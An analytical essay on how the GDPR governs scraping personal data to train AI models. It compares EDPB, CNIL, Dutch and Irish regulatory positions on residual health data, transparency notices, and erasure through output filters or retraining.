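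Privacy World points out a weakness in the analogy. The Court could be flexible with search engines because they can undo the harm to one person by removing a link, and that person can check that it is gone. A developer cannot easily remove one person's data from a trained model. The EDPB acknowledges this in the same draft, and mentions machine unlearning, a set of techniques for removing the influence of particular data, only as a possible future alternative to retraining.

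The best reply is that removing a search link doesn't delete the article, which stays online and may still appear under other search terms. It only stops the article from appearing when someone searches for the person's name. A chatbot that refuses to disclose a named person's illness gives similar protection, and its developer can also delete the post from the dataset before training the next version. The Court's starting point, that an operator cannot check the whole web in advance, applies equally to crawlers for AI training and for search engines.

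This reply works best for a model that the developer runs on its own servers, where it can add and test a filter. It works poorly for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can remove the filters and the developer cannot recall the copies. Anyone can search for their own name and see the links, but a forum user has no comparable way to learn what a model has memorised. Since the Court's solution relies on people making requests, this difference seriously weakens the analogy even for a well-filtered chatbot.

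One court has accepted a similar argument. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on its users' public posts, and drew on the search-engine ruling when it dealt with sensitive data. The court was deciding an urgent application, and the posts came from Meta's own platforms, so the judgment gives only limited support to companies that scrape other people's sites. The Court of Justice has not ruled on the question.

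### Whether the forum's health data are incidental

The company in the example cannot use the analogy because it chose a forum about illness and so collected health data on purpose. A stronger argument that it needs patients' own descriptions of their symptoms would help it show necessity under Article 6, but would also make it clearer that the collection was intentional, which hurts its case under Article 9.

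A developer that crawls millions of sites and picks up a cyclist's remark about a heart condition is in a much better position, because it did not look for the remark and could hardly have predicted it. A broad crawl that happens to include the health forum is harder to judge. The developer did not single out the forum but could have blocked it by name or by category, and both the EDPB and the CNIL advise developers to exclude such sites. If the developer did not try to block the forum, it will struggle to show that it did what it could to avoid collecting the data.

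At this scale, even residual data can concern many people. If one post in a thousand mentions the writer's health, a crawl of a billion posts collects a million that do. The EDPB's conditions depend on the developer's intentions and efforts, and set no upper limit on the amount of residual data.

### Criticism from privacy groups and industry

EPIC, an American privacy organisation, told the EDPB on 30 October that the draft should state more firmly when companies cannot lawfully scrape for AI training, which in its view is "nearly always". It also objects to the exclusion of data brokers. The draft's most useful safeguards apply before collection, and a broker that assembles a dataset for general sale may never apply them. The GDPR still binds the broker, and a developer that buys the dataset is responsible for how it uses it, but by the time of the sale it is too late to exclude a forum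 from the scrape.

The Dutch authority now partly agrees with EPIC. It found in 2025 that most generative models do not comply with the law under current scraping practices, according to PPC Land.

Companies complain that the draft demands too much. In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, expects businesses to be surprised by the level of detail and thinks controls on sensitive data and memorisation may be among the hardest parts. In *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, Zyte, which sells scraping services and so has a commercial interest in the outcome, criticises the weight the draft gives to robots.txt. It argues that turning a thirty-year-old technical standard into a legal barrier will disenfranchise users and create accidental monopolies. It has a point, because the site's owner, rather than its users, writes the file, and a platform that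 blocks outside crawlers may still train on its users' posts.

Privacy World makes a more basic criticism that, under the draft, a developer can comply by documenting its criteria, filters and monitoring, even though it may not know what it has collected and cannot reliably remove what the model has learned. The law often sets standards of diligence when results are uncertain. But if the EDPB means to set one here, EPIC is right to worry that a company could document its scraping thoroughly and still harm many people.

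### What the Digital Omnibus would add

The Commission's Digital Omnibus would add rules on both issues to the GDPR. According to the slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, one clause would let AI providers rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI if they add safeguards and give people an unconditional right to opt out. Another would create an exception for "residual" sensitive data. Under the Commission's text, a developer would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any that it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

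In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, objects that everything people have ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use". This overstates the proposal, which keeps the balancing test. But an opt-out helps only people who know a company has their data, and the patients on the forum may never find out.

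Industry is also dissatisfied. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, complains in its *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026) that national laws could still require consent, which might produce 27 different regimes. It also opposes any wording about data "memorised" in models, arguing that models learn patterns and do not store copies of their training data. The extraction experiments on GPT-2 and ChatGPT contradict this as a general claim.

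The clause on legitimate interest does little to weaken the argument that existing law is enough, because developers can already rely on that basis. Its main addition is an unconditional right to object, which benefits the public. Today people can object only on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the EDPB treats an unconditional opt-out as a voluntary safeguard.

The clause on sensitive data is more awkward for Le Grand's position. None of the exceptions in Article 9 clearly fits a stray health remark in a training set, so the EDPB has to rely on a case about search engines. A legislature can write down what the law already implies so that companies can rely on it, but here the implication is disputed, and the proposed exception would not require a developer to resemble a search engine.

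*The legal basis of legitimate interest* (CNIL, 2026) recalls that the CNIL has called for new legislation specific to scraping, and presents the CNIL's advice as what applies in the absence of such legislation. The GDPR clearly governs the scraping of personal data, as Le Grand maintains, but a developer that crawls the open web cannot be sure it is complying until the legislature or the Court of Justice settles how Article 9 applies.

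## Purpose, minimisation, transparency and individual rights

A developer with a legal basis for its training data must still follow the GDPR's other rules, and some people in the field doubt that anyone training a large model can. In 2023 the CNIL heard the objection that four principles would hinder or even prevent AI research and products: purpose limitation, data minimisation, limits on how long organisations may keep data, and restrictions on reusing it. That October, the CNIL answered that AI development is compatible with all four if developers meet certain conditions.

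The CNIL lets developers keep training data for a long time if they can justify it, because a good dataset costs a lot to build and sometimes becomes a standard for a research field. According to the CNIL's *AI and GDPR* (2025), developers must also keep the data secure. They may reuse a dataset that someone else has put online, unless the collection was manifestly unlawful. They should check, for example, that the dataset's description names the source and that no authority has banned its use, but the CNIL doesn't expect them to verify that the original collector met every duty under the GDPR. This makes reuse practical, but it leaves the people in the dataset dependent on the first collector's good conduct.

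### Stating a purpose for a general-purpose model

Purpose limitation looks harder to reconcile with a general-purpose model. The developer has to state its purpose before collecting the data, but its customers may later use the model to draft contracts or tutor children.

The CNIL accepts that nobody can list every use in advance. It asks the developer to name the type of system, such as a large language model, and the functions it could technically perform. A stated purpose of "the development and improvement of an AI system" is too broad. As good practice, the developer can also state which foreseeable capabilities carry the most risk, which functions it has excluded by design, and how it will release the model. In *GDPR preconditions for generative AI* (2025), the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, similarly asks for at least some context, such as the model's functions or whether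 the developer intends to sell it.

If the company that scraped a forum for people with chronic illnesses says its purpose is to train a language model that answers questions and summarises text, it can't later mine the posts to sell patient profiles to insurers, because the two purposes are incompatible. Even a broad purpose therefore protects the patients against some kinds of reuse. But it does little to limit what the company collects, since almost any text could help such a model, and the CNIL has made the rule workable partly by accepting this weaker limit.

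### Minimisation in very large datasets

The GDPR requires data minimisation but sets no maximum size for training sets. The CNIL and the EDPB both conclude that a developer may train on very large volumes of data if it works out beforehand which personal data it needs.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, which co-organised the Brussels Privacy Symposium in October 2025, Lorelien Hoet of Microsoft said there that people used to equate data minimisation with less data, but that AI needs data that are accurate, complete and representative. This is a fair point about text in general, since a model trained on a narrow sample would serve many people badly, but a model can learn how patients describe pain without learning their phone numbers.

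In its draft guidelines on scraping, the EDPB asks developers to consider, before they scrape, whether synthetic (artificially generated) data would do instead. They should also define precise collection criteria and make an inventory of the data. They should filter out categories they don't need, such as bank transactions or locations, and skip sites that mainly serve minors or that block scrapers. During and after collection, they should remove data with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers. Where feasible, they should replace real data with synthetic data, or anonymise or pseudonymise what remains.

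Le Grand's suggestions in the July 2026 broadcast come from this list. According to White, he mentioned syntax-based filtering, anonymisation, and replacing real data with synthetic data where possible. Syntax-based filtering searches for patterns of characters. On the health forum it would catch a patient's phone number, but it would miss a remark that the writer's sister, who teaches at the village school, has the same disease. Anyone who knows the village could identify the sister. Anonymising free text has the same problem, because identifying details can appear anywhere in a sentence. Synthetic posts avoid this problem only if the system that generates them does not copy real ones, and they may lack the everyday wording that made the forum useful.

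A developer that takes all these steps will hold less personal data, but after a broad crawl it still can't be sure what is left. The EDPB admits it is "not obvious" how such a developer can meet the principle of accountability, the duty to be able to prove compliance, but insists that the developer must do so. Privacy World objects that the EDPB restates duties written for a controller that knows what it holds, without explaining what accountability means for one that cannot know. That is a gap for broad crawls, but it doesn't help the company that scraped the health forum, which could tell what the site contained before it collected anything.

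In its 2026 checklist for organisations that adopt generative AI, the Dutch data protection authority first asks whether they can reach their goal without personal data, according to GRC Report's *Dutch Privacy Regulator Draws GDPR Guardrails for Generative AI*.

### When a public notice is enough

A company that obtains personal data from a source other than the person concerned normally has to tell that person. Article 14(5)(b) of the GDPR lifts this duty where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the company must then publish the information it would have given them.

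To rely on the exception, the company has to compare the effort of telling people with the effect on them of not knowing. Under the EDPB's draft, it makes this comparison for the dataset as a whole, and considers how many people are involved, how old the data are and what safeguards it has adopted. The EDPB gives an example on each side:

- A developer collects pages from social media and discussion forums going back twenty years. They contain no direct identifiers and may concern millions of people. It may publish a notice on its website.
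- A developer fine-tunes a model on two years of discussions in a closed group of 5,000 people, and has their full names and email addresses. It has to inform each of them.

The company in the health-forum example could probably publish a notice, since most users write under pseudonyms and it has no way to contact them. The EDPB warns that controllers should not routinely use the exception outside archiving, research and statistics. But under the EDPB's reasoning, developers that crawl the open web will normally qualify for it.

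The authorities differ on what the notice must contain. The EDPB wants the developer to list its sources as fully as possible, describe the types of source it has left out, and explain why. For a general-purpose model with many sources, the CNIL generally accepts the categories of sources or a few key examples. A patient could look for her forum in the list the EDPB wants, but a notice that met only the CNIL's standard might just mention health websites.

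Privacy World doubts that either kind of notice helps, because "in practice" it is "read by no one". Patients have little reason to visit an AI company's website, and both authorities suggest spreading the information more widely, for example through online articles, as an additional safeguard. A detailed list is still useful to journalists and privacy groups, who can search it and alert the forum's users. Developers can easily comply with the transparency requirement, but the information reaches most people only if someone else passes it on.

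### One erasure request

Suppose a patient does find out and asks the company to erase her posts. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) explains how a developer should respond.

The company first has to find her data. If it removed user names before training, that protects her privacy but may make her data impossible to find. The GDPR does not oblige the company to keep identifying details just to answer such requests. She can help it find her data by supplying her user name or the addresses of the pages. The CNIL suggests, but does not require, that developers index scraped text by web address so that they can search it.

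Once the company has found the posts in its dataset, it can delete them as it would in any other large database. She is entitled to deletion if no exception in Article 9 allowed the company to process her health data. The company must also inform anyone it gave the dataset to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It has one month to answer her, and can extend this by two months if the request is complex.

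The trained model is much harder to deal with. Each post's influence is spread across the parameters, so the company can't find the parameters that hold her diagnosis and delete them. It has to test whether the model has memorised her posts, which the CNIL recommends doing with carefully chosen prompts. The patient can propose her own, such as the opening of one of her posts for the model to continue. If the model reproduces her words, the company must confirm this, and show her examples of the outputs if she has asked for a copy of her data. If the tests find nothing but can't rule out memorisation, it should tell her that too.

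If the model has memorised the posts, the company can retrain it without them or filter its outputs. Retraining removes the posts from the model, and the company can do it periodically to handle many requests at once. It then has to supply the new version to its customers, if necessary with a contract that requires them to use it. A filter only blocks answers that would reveal the posts. The CNIL accepts a filter where retraining would be disproportionate, provided the company shows that users cannot circumvent it. The CNIL prefers filters that mask personal data in general to a blacklist of people who have made requests, because the company would have to keep the list secure and gaps in the outputs could reveal who is on it.

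Some chatbots search the web while they answer, and one of these could also reveal her diagnosis by quoting the live forum page. Changing the model would not prevent this, so she would have to send her request to whoever supplies the search function, or to the forum.

### Retraining against filtering

To decide whether retraining is proportionate, the CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could do against the cost to the company. In its first example, a public figure asks a developer to erase him from a large language model that gives accurate information about his public role, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is very expensive. In the second, a man discovers that an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of his claim, and the developer must in principle offer him a solution.

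The patient's case resembles the insurance claim because the information is private and the model discloses it. But a large language model costs far more to retrain than a specialised insurance tool. On the CNIL's reasoning, the company would probably have to filter the model's outputs now and leave her posts out of the training data for the next version.

Theodore Christakis, a law professor at Université Grenoble Alpes, told the 2025 symposium that the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, was much stricter. He said it required a developer to retrain its model for every erasure request and did not consider that an output filter could also work. The authority's May 2025 text only partly supports his account. The authority calls retraining "currently the only solution" and holds that filters do not replace people's rights, but it does not demand a new training run after each request.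 A developer can comply by phasing out old models quickly and training their successors without the person's data, which is close to the periodic retraining that the CNIL recommends.

The two authorities still disagree about a developer that keeps an old model in service. The CNIL may let the developer rely on a filter indefinitely, while the Dutch authority's consultation draft contains no such exception. Because that text was a draft, the comparison applies to the Dutch authority's position when Christakis spoke. The Dutch authority has since published guidance for developers, which Digital Government's *Working with generative AI?* (2026) describes as its initial interpretation of the law.

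In its draft, the Dutch authority also advises companies that license a model to agree by contract that the provider will supply a new one when someone makes a valid request, because these companies usually have no training data and cannot retrain the model themselves. The authority does not consider the supply of the model lawful without such agreements.

Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe, a digital-rights organisation, argued at the symposium that technical complexity or impossibility should never justify non-compliance. She also warned against treating data protection as an "obligation of means", a duty to make an effort rather than achieve a result. The CNIL disagrees. It accepts that cost or technical impossibility may sometimes justify refusing a request, on the grounds that the right to erasure is not absolute. If a single request could force a developer to repeat a long and expensive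 training run, the cost would often be out of proportion to the benefit, especially for a public figure whose career is already widely documented.

The defence is much weaker for the patient. The company chose to train on her posts with a method it knew it could not easily reverse. If cost counts as an excuse, the developers of the largest models will have the best one. The law also favours the company less here than in the public figure's case. Article 17's exceptions to erasure do not include cost. A company can cite its own compelling reasons against a person's objection to lawful processing, but the patient argues that the company had no right to process her health data at all.

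Lázaro Cabrera did not insist on retraining either. Later in the discussion she said that authorities should emphasise safeguards over such rigid obligations. Her view is close to the CNIL's when a filter demonstrably works, because the patient then gets most of the result she wanted. If users can get past the filter, it fails the CNIL's test, and the company owes the patient a better remedy.

### What the Irish authority reports

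Most of the evidence about what large developers do in practice comes from Ireland, where many of them have their European headquarters. Companies can voluntarily approach the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) before they launch a product, and the DPC makes recommendations without issuing a binding decision. Its report on this work from 2021 to 2025, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), describes a significant increase in AI cases.

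In May, before the report came out, deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan said the DPC had dealt with companies about roughly 180 AI products and services in those five years, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. AI now accounts for 25% of the DPC's contact with controllers, and generative AI for 79% of that share. The figures show that companies seek the regulator's advice on a large scale, but they do not measure how often companies follow it or how many people have succeeded in getting their data out of a model.

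According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read once users connected their email or messaging accounts. The DPC told them that this would not comply with the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. People who write to the user of such an agent probably don't know that it has access to their messages, so an opt-out would have done little for them. Several companies also promised not to train on special category data. The DPC is still in talks with the companies and has said it will take further action where necessary.

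This is good evidence that the GDPR can change what developers do, because the regulator relied on existing law to stop a planned use of personal data. But the DPC did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot easily check whether they keep their word. Not collecting data is also easier than removing it from a finished model, so we learn little from this episode about whether developers can remove it.

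Guido Scorza of the Italian authority told the symposium that formal enforcement had also led some companies to withdraw services and others to identify a legal basis or introduce opt-outs. He acknowledged that authorities still struggle to enforce their decisions outside Europe and that conventional regulation is often too slow for AI.

### Whether national differences undermine the framework

The outcome of the patient's request could depend on the country. Denmark's data-protection authority shares Hamburg's position that large language models contain no personal data, according to IAPP's *Why data subjects' rights to LLM training data are not relevant*. On that view, she could have her posts deleted from the dataset but could not demand any change to the model. In France, she could expect a filter or retraining, depending on what is proportionate. Under the Dutch draft, she could expect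 the company to replace the model.

A company that licenses the model would face similar uncertainty. The Dutch draft forbids the company to use the model if the model is not anonymous and the company learns that the training data included special category data. The EDPB's 2024 opinion contains no such general ban and requires a case-by-case assessment.

Gloria González Fuster, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, complained at the symposium that the EDPB keeps promising consistency but has not fully delivered it. The EDPB can narrow the differences between authorities with binding decisions and opinions. Its 2024 opinion, which the Irish authority requested to get agreement on the main questions, did not follow the Hamburg authority's position.

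The EDPB's draft on scraping leans towards the French position on filters. If a system reveals sensitive data, the EDPB wants the developer to stop the disclosure immediately, for example with a stronger output filter. The draft also says that machine unlearning might one day replace "output filters or retraining", which suggests that the EDPB regards both as acceptable for now. But the draft concerns the collection of data, and does not settle what a developer must do when someone requests erasure.

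The authorities largely agree that a general-purpose model can have a valid purpose and that a dataset can be very large. They disagree mainly about what should happen after a model has memorised someone's data. The GDPR therefore remains a common framework for building models, but it protects people unequally once a model exists. Developers also cannot be certain that a filter will satisfy every authority.

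### Where Le Grand and the CNIL agree

Le Grand and the CNIL agree most clearly on what a developer should do before training. Both recommend filtering and anonymisation and see a use for synthetic data. The CNIL prioritises anonymising the training data because it considers the remedies for a finished model unsatisfactory in many cases.

Le Grand said that residual sensitive data need not make training unlawful if the controller takes measures to prevent their dissemination. This also fits the CNIL's acceptance of output filters, but he was talking about collecting data. White reports nothing from him about how to state a purpose for a general-purpose model, what a company must do when a person asks for erasure, or when retraining becomes disproportionate. His remarks therefore don't show whether he agrees with the French or the Dutch authority.
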